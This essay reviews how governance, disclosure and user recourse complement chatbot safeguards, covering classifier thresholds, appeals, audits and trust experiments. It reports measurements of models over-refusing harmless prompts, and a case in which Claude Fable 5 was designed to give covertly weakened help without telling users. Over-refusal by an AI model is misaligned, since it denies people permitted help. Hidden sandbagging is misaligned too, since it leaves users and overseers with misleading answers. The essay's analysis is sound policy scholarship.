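# Governance, disclosure and user recourse as complements to technical AI safeguards

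## What technical safeguards do, and what governance, disclosure and recourse add

A technical safeguard is a measure that a developer builds into an AI model, or into the software around it, to prevent harm. Companies that offer chatbots to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run automated filters over conversations, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These measures make mistakes, and each reflects decisions made by people at the company. For both reasons, critics of a purely technical approach argue that non-technical measures are also needed, usually governance, disclosure and recourse. Governance is the standing rules and bodies that determine who makes safety decisions about a model, what procedure they follow and who checks them. Disclosure is the information a developer publishes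 about its models, safeguards, incidents and enforcement. Recourse is any route by which an affected person can have someone look again at a decision or a harm. The effect of these measures on an AI system's safety or fairness can differ from their effect on how people feel about it.

### How the safeguards of a chatbot fit together

The layers of safeguards start with a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with a developer's models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the staff who write the policy work with the teams that train the model, so that Claude learns to decline requests for malicious code or fraud but keeps talking, with care, to a person who mentions self-harm. It also describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time once the model is public, each looking for a particular kind of violation. When a classifier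 flags a violation, the software can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer entirely.

Other measures cover the user's account as well as the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools scan ChatGPT use for signs of violence or other violations, and trained staff then review flagged content along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. The staff can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, including from any other accounts they hold. OpenAI notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible danger to others.

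The layers also affect one another. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, accounts that the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. A mistaken rating can therefore lead to repeated mistaken refusals.

Every layer can fail in two ways: it can miss harm (a false negative) or block legitimate use (a false positive). Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They gave the models harmless and toxic prompts from four public test sets, and had two of the larger models among the 21 sort the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe. On one test set,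 the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese model of similar size, kept both errors below 1%. Some refusals were absurd. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. Most of the models tested are small and by now old, and the harm figures are less reliable than the refusal figures because the two judging models agreed far less about harmful answers than about refusals.

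Developers can partly control how often a classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, it blocked almost every query and sent the user to a weaker model instead.

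Engineers can recover much of this loss. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten set of rules and a retrained classifier had cut the biology diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. An earlier redesign, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, cut refusals of harmless queries from 0.38% to 0.05%. It used a first filter that takes little compute to pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger second one, where the old system might have refused outright. Both errors can fall together, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports they did in GPT-6 Astra. But the developer still has to choose the margin, however good the classifier is. For Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wider margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, although the classifiers misfired less than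 they had at the launch of Fable 5.

### An invented example: flagging a million accounts

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break its usage policy. A detector catches 95% of the rule-breaking accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 950 rule-breaking accounts and misses 50. It also flags 4,995 of the other 999,000, so 84% of the 5,945 flagged accounts belong to people who did nothing wrong.

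The detector is not broken. Half a percent of a very large group is simply more than 95% of a very small one. If *p* is the share of accounts that break the rules, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then the innocent share of all flagged accounts is

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more wrong flags than correct ones. A company that automatically banned every flagged account would ban about five innocent users for each guilty one.

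Better engineering that cut *f* to 0.05% would reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged to about 500, or 34% of all flagged accounts. Human review also helps. If reviewers clear nine in ten of the innocent accounts and uphold the flags on nine in ten of the guilty ones, the original detector leads to 855 deserved bans and about 500 undeserved ones.

Engineering cannot remove the choice of where to set the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting of the same detector would catch 99% of rule-breakers but flag 2% of everyone else. The company would catch 40 more guilty accounts and flag 14,985 more innocent ones, roughly 375 for every extra catch. That may be justified if the 40 are trying to make a nerve agent, but clearly not if they are sending spam. The choice depends on how much weight to give each group's losses, which the error rates cannot settle.

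So three questions outlast any improvement in the detector: who set the threshold, who can check it, and what an innocent user can do.

Developers usually set the thresholds for their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early account of its enforcement, mentions thresholds that the company continually refines and a team that audits its classifiers. Outsiders sometimes cause a threshold to change, and not always in users' favour. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

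AI systems are hard to check from outside. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters refused some of their test prompts or rerouted them to a weaker model.

OpenAI states that people can appeal enforcement decisions, and Anthropic offers feedback buttons and an appeal form for flagged requests. But a user blocked by mistake may still have to pay for the request. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before Claude produces any output if they trigger the filters for biology, frontier AI development or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories.

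### What the companions would have to do

In the invented example, governance would have to make an identifiable person choose between 0.5% and 2% and record the reasons, rather than leave the choice to the unrecorded discretion of the team that runs the detector. A colleague or an outside body would have the power to object. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that firms lack independence when they monitor themselves and that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies elsewhere, which is a reason to involve an outside body. It also argues more broadly that harms arise from models, people and institutions together, so a tested model may still do damage in use.

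Disclosure would have to let an outsider work out that 84% of flagged users are innocent. The company could truthfully announce that its detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of innocent accounts, and hardly any reader would guess that most flagged users are innocent. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows another way published rates can mislead. The system it studies looks for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI model reads, and refers many cases to a human reviewer. If those referrals count as detections, a single run catches 94.77% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 11.70%; if they don't, the same run catches 0.80% with a false-positive rate of 1.51%. A reader couldn't tell from either pair of numbers that 68.5% of all traffic goes to a reviewer. A useful disclosure would therefore give the number of accounts flagged,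 reviewed, banned and restored, and define each term.

Recourse would have to start with notifying the 4,995 innocent users that the company has flagged them, and for what, so that they can respond. They then need a reviewer with the authority to reverse the decision and, if the reviewer finds a mistake, redress such as a restored account or perhaps a refund. Such an appeal is only one form of recourse, because anyone defrauded by one of the 50 missed accounts also needs help but has no ban to appeal.

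A safeguard that Anthropic hid from users shows why people need to be told about a safeguard before they can contest it. The system card for Fable 5, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, ran to 319 pages. One paragraph revealed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Users could not have contested these answers, because they looked like ordinary ones. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that within a day of the launch, after an outcry from researchers, it promised to make the safeguard visible. Disclosure led to this change only because outsiders read the document and objected. In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company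 explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

Anthropic answered its critics, but it was under no evident obligation to do so. Accountability differs from publicity because it includes that obligation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not have the power to punish. Bovens includes ombudsmen, who in many countries can only make recommendations, because others may act on their findings. But some consequence must be possible. Transparency alone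 does not qualify as accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Consultation beforehand does not qualify either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from the looser use of "accountable" as praise for an organisation that behaves well.

By this test, the company in the example would be accountable for its threshold if, say, a regulator could demand the reasons for the 0.5%, inspect a sample of the flagged accounts, and order a change or impose a fine. Neither publishing the error rates nor having its own staff hear appeals is enough.

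### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the case for governance, disclosure and recourse appeals to trust, a word that can also mean trustworthiness. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) uses Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can control it. Trust in this sense is a state of the user, whereas trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability of the system or company that would make the trust well placed. Users' trust does not closely track trustworthiness. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a person's own expertise and personality predicted trust in AI. A user may therefore trust or distrust a system, whether or not it is trustworthy.

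| | Users trust it | Users distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is trustworthy** | Users rely on it and are right to | Safe but distrusted: users forgo benefits they could have had |
| **The system is not trustworthy** | Trusted but unsafe: users expose themselves to harm | Users stay away and are right to |

A system that is trusted but unsafe is more dangerous than one that is safe but distrusted. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) argues that chatbots feel safe to use while their makers disclose selectively, naming broad categories of training data but withholding the specifics. A polished safety page and an appeal button could also make a system feel safer than it is if nobody competent read the appeals. *Worthy of Trust*, a 2025 ECPR conference panel convened by political scientists, complained that advice on raising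 public trust in AI often ignores whether the systems deserve it.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) addresses systems that are safe but distrusted. Buyers and regulators cannot tell whether a company runs careful internal controls or only claims to be responsible, so the paper proposes independent certification. That would help only if certificates were hard for careless companies to get.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds a condition that the table leaves out. It argues that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness could change how much people trust the system. Someone may trust a good system because of its friendly tone, and would keep trusting it if it got worse. The same test applies to an appeal process or a published audit. If it raises trust by the same amount whether or not it corrects any errors,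 the added trust is unwarranted, even if the system is safe.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Few studies can observe both how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. Theory can explain why governance, disclosure or recourse might work or fail. According to procedural justice research, people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the process seems fair, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more transparency helps people place their trust better. Neither argument can be used to estimate how large the effect is for a chatbot.

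Experiments can isolate how a certificate or an appeal option affects attitudes by showing it to only some participants. Unless they also vary how good the system is, they can't show whether trust matches its quality. Surveys reach more people, but the opinions they record may not match behaviour. Both methods usually rely on questionnaires, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) notes that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust. That matters if distrust is more than low trust, because a certificate or appeal option that raises trust might either reduce warranted suspicion or leave it unchanged, and a study that measures only trust would not show which.

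Audits of company documents show what developers publish and what they leave out, but not whether the published claims are true. Records of bans and appeals come closer to measuring trustworthiness, because a reversed ban is a corrected error if the reviewer was right. But these records cover only the users who complained, so a low number of appeals may mean that the company made few mistakes or that users couldn't find the appeal form. Older systems of appeal and audit have longer records, but they come from settings that differ from chatbots, so one has to argue for their relevance case by case. Reports of single cases can prove that a board, a court or a regulator once changed a company's conduct, but they give little indication of how often that happens.

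## The theoretical case for non-technical complements, and the case against

The case for adding governance, disclosure and recourse to technical safeguards rests on four arguments. The argument from accident research is about preventing harm, and the one from auditing is about whether outsiders can tell a careful developer from a careless one. The argument from social psychology is about getting people to accept decisions, and the one from game theory is about whether anyone has a reason to enforce the rules.

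### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex, partly automated systems such as aircraft and power stations. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses it to criticise the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. The argument has three premises:

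1. Harm arises from the way a model interacts with its users, with other software and with the organisations that deploy it.
2. A technical safeguard changes the model or the software around it, but not the users or the organisations.
3. A system can do harm even when every technical part of it works as designed.

If all three are true, technical safeguards cannot make an AI system safe on their own.

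To support the third premise, which is the least obvious, Dobbe borrows a distinction from the engineer Nancy Leveson: a single part can be reliable, but only a whole system can be safe. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, since an accurate facial recognition system can be used to persecute a minority. It is also not necessary. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but planes still fly safely because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

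*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American health care model that selected patients for extra care by using their medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that this measure would produce it.

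Recourse can also be part of a system's safety, because overturning a wrong decision quickly limits the harm it does. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues that a proper safety analysis would have treated the wrongful classification of a family as a hazard and required a legal route for disputing it.

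One objection is that if no single component can make a system safe, neither can a regulator or an appeals panel, since these are components too. Another is that some harms depend mostly on the model. A model that cannot explain how to make a nerve agent is safer than one that can, almost regardless of who uses it. Kroll and colleagues accept much of this. They see a place for technical work and say that organisational measures can improve safety but never "solve" it. The argument therefore shows that technical safeguards are insufficient, but not which non-technical measures work or how much they add.

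Two of the bolder claims in this literature are harder to defend. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety requirements make sense only for a known setting. But one chatbot can be safer than another in most of the settings where people use them. Kroll and colleagues decline to treat AI itself, or hypothetical future systems, as a source of disaster. Anyone who thinks a very capable model could pursue harmful aims of its own will give work on the model more weight than Kroll and colleagues' examples suggest.

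### Claims that outsiders can check

The second argument is that outsiders need institutions that can check what a developer says about how it trains, tests and monitors its models. Outsiders cannot see this work themselves, and the developer's word alone is weak evidence because a developer benefits from sounding careful whether or not it is.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and people can use evidence to judge how likely it is to be true. A promise to follow a stated protocol for handling data meets this test much better than a promise to act in society's interests. They point out that airplane passengers rely on the laws, norms and institutions behind a manufacturer's safety claims, rather than on its publicity department's word that safety matters.

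Brundage and colleagues first discuss independent auditors. Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting users' privacy and not helping criminals, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged access can check a developer's claim without publishing the material behind it. Brundage and colleagues think this would also help developers trust one another, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners is under pressure to cut them too.

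*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem. A company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a company that says little avoids these risks. The result resembles what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally. Careful developers then cannot recover what they spend on care. Investors seem to have the same difficulty as these buyers. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

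The strongest objection is that an auditor can verify a claim that is true but irrelevant to the danger. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed successfully in a military tanker. The version in the new aircraft differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A developer could likewise get an auditor to confirm its model's refusal rate on a standard test when the danger lies in how customers have connected the model to their own software.

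Auditors may also grow too close to the companies they audit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes public-interest governance of certifiers, disclosure of their conflicts of interest, and regular checks on whether certifiers reach similar results. Brundage and colleagues hope that reputation will help, as it does in accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors. But they concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not be enough without public bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. So the argument supports audits only where someone other than the developer chooses which claims to test.

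### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Even a good detector flags some innocent users, and users dislike being banned even when the ban is correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice to AI. According to the theory, people judge an authority partly by how it decides, not only by whether they win. They are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them, and to comply with the rules, when they get voice (a chance to put their side), neutrality, respectful treatment and reasons they can understand. On this account, anyone who wants lasting cooperation should provide these.

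A person whose chatbot account has been closed should receive notice and a review by someone who had no part in the original decision and who gives a reasoned answer by a published deadline. Abiri adds that a failure to reply should never count as a refusal, and that a public register should record appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes.

Abiri defines legitimacy as people's belief that those who hold power exercise it rightfully. By this definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media companies gave people far greater means to speak and organise, yet many users questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules.

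Legitimacy in this sense is a belief, so a bad system can have it too. Abiri reports a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate, even online censorship, although signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. An appeal form may likewise make a careless policy on bans more acceptable.

Abiri replies that form without substance is fragile, especially in democracies, and that people lose faith in a procedure once they see it as theatre. A review has substance only if the reviewer has guaranteed access to the record, the company cannot narrow the reviewer's remit at will, and the remedies change the outcome and, where necessary, the rule. But the loss of faith depends on people finding out that the procedure is theatre. Someone who appeals once sees one result and cannot tell whether the reviewers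 reverse 1% of bans or 40%. Procedural justice can therefore make a company more trustworthy only if it comes with published results or an outside body that sees many cases.

Even a sincere procedure has a limit when a private company runs it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, can make Meta's moderation of speech seem more legitimate, but it cannot justify Meta having that power in the first place.

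### A game among users, developers and regulators

The fourth argument is about incentives. Rules protect users only if someone enforces them, and enforcement costs money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy peers who are doing better instead of calculating the best move.

Each round has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user chooses whether to adopt an AI system. The developer builds it safely, at an extra cost *c*, or unsafely. The regulator enforces the rules, at a cost *r*, or does nothing. If the user adopts, the developer earns revenue *s* and the regulator receives funding *F*. If the regulator enforces the rules and the developer is unsafe, the regulator imposes a penalty *u* on the developer, at a further cost *v* to itself. The user gains *b* from a safe system and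 *εb* from an unsafe one, where *ε* is below 1 and is negative if the unsafe system is worse for the user than no system.

| If the user adopts | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer, regulator enforces | *b* | *s* − *c* | *F* − *r* |
| Safe developer, regulator does nothing | *b* | *s* − *c* | *F* |
| Unsafe developer, regulator enforces | *εb* | *s* − *u* | *F* − *r* − *v* |
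| Unsafe developer, regulator does nothing | *εb* | *s* | *F* |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer still pays *c* and an enforcing regulator still pays *r*.

The regulator does better by doing nothing in every row, and also when the user does not adopt the system. Regulators copy those that save money by not enforcing, until none enforce. Developers then face no penalty, so they stop paying for safety. Users adopt the unsafe system if *ε* is positive and avoid it if *ε* is negative. A heavier penalty does not change this outcome, because no regulator imposes it.

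Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. One is for the government to pay regulators a reward *g* for each unsafe developer that they catch. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt and *y* the share of developers who are safe. Enforcing then beats doing nothing when

*x*(1 − *y*)(*g* − *v*) > *r*.

The left side shrinks to zero as developers become safe, which removes the regulator's reason to enforce. In one set of simulations, *g* − *v* was 1.5, *r* and *c* were 0.5, and *u* was 1.5. With these values, if all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The shares of safe developers and enforcing regulators therefore rise and fall in a cycle. In the simulations with finite populations and cheap regulation, this remedy produced some safe development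 as long as *ε* was positive. Where an unsafe system would leave users worse off, they never adopted, so regulators earned no rewards.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does nothing then loses its funding along with its users. Once all developers are safe and all users adopt, enforcing is worth *F* − *r*, which is positive as long as the funding it protects (*F*) exceeds its cost (*r*). With *F* at 4 and *r* at 0.5, the simulations reached full trust, safe development and lasting enforcement, even when unsafe AI would have harmed users. They did not when *r* was 5, and users who insisted on good regulation then sometimes missed out on systems that would have benefited them even if built unsafely.

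In the model, rewarding regulators can lead to trust and safe development if the technology is not too risky, and discerning users can do the same if regulation is cheap enough. In both cases, the penalty for being unsafe must exceed the cost of being safe.

The main weakness of the second route is that it assumes users know how good their regulators are. Few chatbot users could name the body that audits the chatbot. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could share what they know, and that regulators could announce their planned tests in advance. Large customers may be more realistic candidates for the role of informed user. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes how SOC 2, an independent audit of how a supplier protects data, spread because business buyers demanded it, without any law requiring it.

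The funding assumption is also restrictive. It fits a private audit firm, whose income can depend on whether people use the products it checks, better than a public agency, which taxpayers fund regardless. The model leaves out competition between developers, users' choice among rival systems, and companies' freedom to move to a country with laxer rules. It shows which incentives would be enough under its assumptions, but doesn't measure how strong those incentives are in practice.

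### An invented example: a strict audit and a box-ticking one

Suppose that users trust any developer with a certificate, and that this trust is worth 10 to the developer. A strict audit costs a safe developer 4 and an unsafe one 15. A box-ticking audit, which checks only that certain documents exist, costs either developer 4.

Under the strict audit, a safe developer gains 10 − 4 = 6 by getting the certificate. An unsafe developer would lose 5 (10 − 15 = −5), so it does not apply. Users can therefore infer that a certified developer is safe. Under the box-ticking audit, both kinds of developer gain 6, so both apply. If half of all developers are unsafe, so are half of the certificate holders, and users learn nothing from the certificate. Users who trust it anyway are worse off than if it did not exist.

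To separate safe developers from unsafe ones, an audit must therefore cost the unsafe ones more. The certificate works only if the value of being trusted lies between those two costs. Raising the price of the box-ticking audit from 4 to 9 for everyone would make it look more serious, but both kinds of developer would still buy it.

This condition can fail as the market grows. If being trusted came to be worth 20, an unsafe developer would gain 5 by spending 15 to pass even the strict audit. If it spent the 15 on repairs, it would no longer be unsafe by the time it got the certificate, and the audit would have made the product better. If it spent the 15 on deceiving the auditor, the certificate would no longer be evidence of safety, and the auditor would need better tests.

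### More trust or better-placed trust

Onora O'Neill has argued since the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that the goal should be to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest, rather than to increase trust overall. To do this, people need evidence they can assess. O'Neill doubted that the fashionable remedies of targets, audits and transparency supplied it. Targets can distort the work they measure, and large amounts of information do not help a reader who cannot judge them.

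The objection damages the case for any measure defended only on the grounds that it raises trust. The box-ticking certificate in the invented example is flawed because it raises trust in every developer that holds it, when a good disclosure would sometimes have to lower trust.

*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) draws on research that treats distrust as useful in itself. A person can trust a company's competence while distrusting its integrity. On this view, regulators should encourage "watchful trust", in which people rely on a system while someone keeps checking it. Governance can also build in distrust, as constitutions do with checks and balances, by assuming from the start that people and machines will fail. An appeal route designed this way would be worth having even if it didn't increase anyone's trust.

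A high level of trust may not last, either. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* models how public trust and controversies about AI affect each other over time. In the model, whether a scandal fades or grows depends on factors such as how strongly one controversy contributes to the next and how long its effects last, not on how much people trusted the system beforehand. Both trusted and distrusted systems can therefore be stable or fragile. The model has no variable for whether the AI system is fair, so stability is not evidence of fairness.

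Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the European Commission of blurring O'Neill's distinction in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. In practice, they argue, its proposal treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement, and the proposal left much of that judgement to the companies that wanted to sell the systems. For many high-risk uses, a developer could rely on its own internal checks. The proposal gave no defined role to the citizens these systems would affect, often through public services they could not avoid.

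Their second complaint is about timing. They argue that a system and the institution using it must keep earning trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that a label given before a product goes on sale cannot establish it. The Act as adopted does go beyond such a label by requiring monitoring and reports of serious incidents after high-risk systems reach the market, but these duties do not settle who should decide which risks are acceptable. The critique also covers only AI in public institutions. It applies less to people who can stop using a chatbot, but almost as much to people whom others harm with one.

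### When procedure replaces safety work

Visible procedures may also displace the work that makes a system safe. A developer has limited money and staff, and outsiders can see a policy document or an appeals page much more easily than a well-tested classifier. In the invented example, a developer that spends 4 on the box-ticking audit has 4 less for repairs, yet gains as much trust as if it had made them.

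Kroll and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Staff fill in safety documents after the decisions are made, just to meet a requirement. Companies satisfy rules against sexual harassment with minimal paperwork and change little else. A mass of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none because it hides the few facts that matter. Internal criticism can become a ritual too. In experiments on teams, appointing someone as devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was only a formality. Abiri calls the equivalent in AI governance "legitimacy-washing".

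Human review carries a similar danger. After an Uber self-driving car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had failed to recognise the victim. Kroll and colleagues use the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. People are also poor backups for automation because their attention lapses when they are not in active control. A chatbot company that gives each reviewer hundreds of flagged accounts an hour could claim human oversight even if the reviewers only confirmed the software's decisions.

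Procedures need not be empty. Kroll and colleagues contrast these rituals with site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Its main tool is the "error budget", the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. When a team has used up the budget, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The procedure has an effect because managers agree to accept delays before they know which launch will be held up. It also helps that outages hurt the company itself. Where harm falls mainly on outsiders, Kroll and colleagues think regulation or other outside pressure has to supply the incentive.

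### What the theories predict

Each of these arguments implies something observable. If the system-safety argument is right, the same model should cause different amounts of harm in organisations that supervise it differently. The argument would be much weaker if incidents depended only on which model an organisation used. The argument also implies that quick, effective appeals should reduce the damage from wrongful bans even if their number stays the same.

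The argument from verifiable claims, together with the signalling example, implies that a certificate should predict fewer incidents only if careless developers find it harder to get than careful ones do. Users may not notice the difference, however. Experiments can test whether people trust a strict certificate and a box-ticking one equally. If they do, buyers or regulators with more expertise will have to choose between certifiers for them.

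Procedural justice theory predicts that people who lose an appeal will accept the result more readily if they had a say and received reasons. A sceptic can accept this and still predict that acceptance will rise just as much when reviewers never reverse a decision. To distinguish appeals that provide a real remedy from those that only make people feel better, a study would also have to vary how often reviewers correct mistakes.

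The regulation game predicts that enforcement will weaken after a period of good behaviour if regulators are rewarded only for catching offenders. Enforcement should last longer where regulators' income or reputation depends on users who can see how well they perform. *Regulating for trust* (2023) analyses 16 factors that affect trust in AI and automation, and concludes that law is more likely to influence trust by regulating which tasks AI may perform than by making people aware that they tend to rely too much on machines.

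The worry about displacement is also testable, though testing it requires data that companies rarely publish. If the worry is correct, developers that add committees, documents and appeal forms should spend less on testing and repairs than similar developers that do not, or have just as many serious incidents. If the procedures work as intended, they should delay some launches, change some thresholds and reverse some bans, at a cost to the company that purely decorative procedures would not impose.

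## Experiments on disclosure, certification and oversight

If the theories are right, information about how a developer behaves and who checks it should help people decide which systems to trust. Only a small part of the research tests this experimentally. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Many of the experiments concern hiring tools, financial advisers or image classifiers, so applying their results to the safety reports and audits of language models takes some inference. Few vary how good the system is, so most cannot show whether any added trust is warranted.

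### What people like to hear about a developer

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. Each company was described by five short statements about its explanations, its attitude to society, the standards it followed, its training data and the range of situations its technology could handle. Every statement had a good, a middling and a bad version. Each participant graded 40 companies. The researchers set aside each person's first 13 grades as practice, which left 16,200.

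Full explanations of the technology raised a company's average grade by 1.82 points over no explanations, and selective explanations raised it by 0.87. A company that considered its technology's benefits for society and used customers' feedback scored 1.52 points higher than one that did neither. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.62, and following national standards added 0.47, so whether the standards came from outside the company mattered more to people than whether they were national or international. Technical performance, called reliability in the study, added only 0.14. The researchers do not state the length of the grading scale, but a company with the worst option on every factor scored about 2.9.

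In a second task, participants chose between two companies that each had one good feature and were otherwise average. They picked the transparent company 72% of the time and the technically versatile one 38% of the time.

These results do not show that people value openness above technology that works, because the gap between the best and worst statements was much wider for transparency than for performance. The worst statement about transparency was that the company explained nothing, while the worst about performance was that the technology could perform its tasks in standard environments. No participant therefore graded a company whose product failed. Prissé and colleagues suspect that participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their needs.

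Participants also never saw an explanation and read only that the company provided one, so the 1.82 points measure the value of a reputation for openness. A company might earn that reputation with a long document that users could not understand. The statements did not describe real systems, so the experiment cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. The researchers recruited participants through Telegram groups, and the sample probably has a higher proportion of students than the population.

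### Certification labels with and without an effect

A certification label is meant to spare people from having to judge explanations themselves. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which such labels raised trust. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional system that decides who gets an interview. Half of them saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points, trust in its goodwill and integrity by 0.84, and intention to use such systems by 1.10.

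The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The plain label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. The first two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages, and most participants lived in Germany. In the third experiment, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, the gains were smaller, at about 0.8 points for trust in competence and 0.55 for intended use. The label worked about as well for a music recommender as for a hiring system. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), an earlier study with 302 people, also found gains at both levels of risk, but larger ones where the stakes were high.

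The third experiment also tested how a label affects competitors. People who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. This reaction is justified if careless developers cannot get the certificate, as signalling theory requires. But if good developers lack the certificate only because they cannot afford it, they lose trust they deserve. De Almeida and colleagues used fictional systems with no specified quality, so their results are consistent with either case.

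*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that certification seals generally left trust unchanged, although it rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Formal verification was the kind of check participants wanted most, even though they understood its seals the least.
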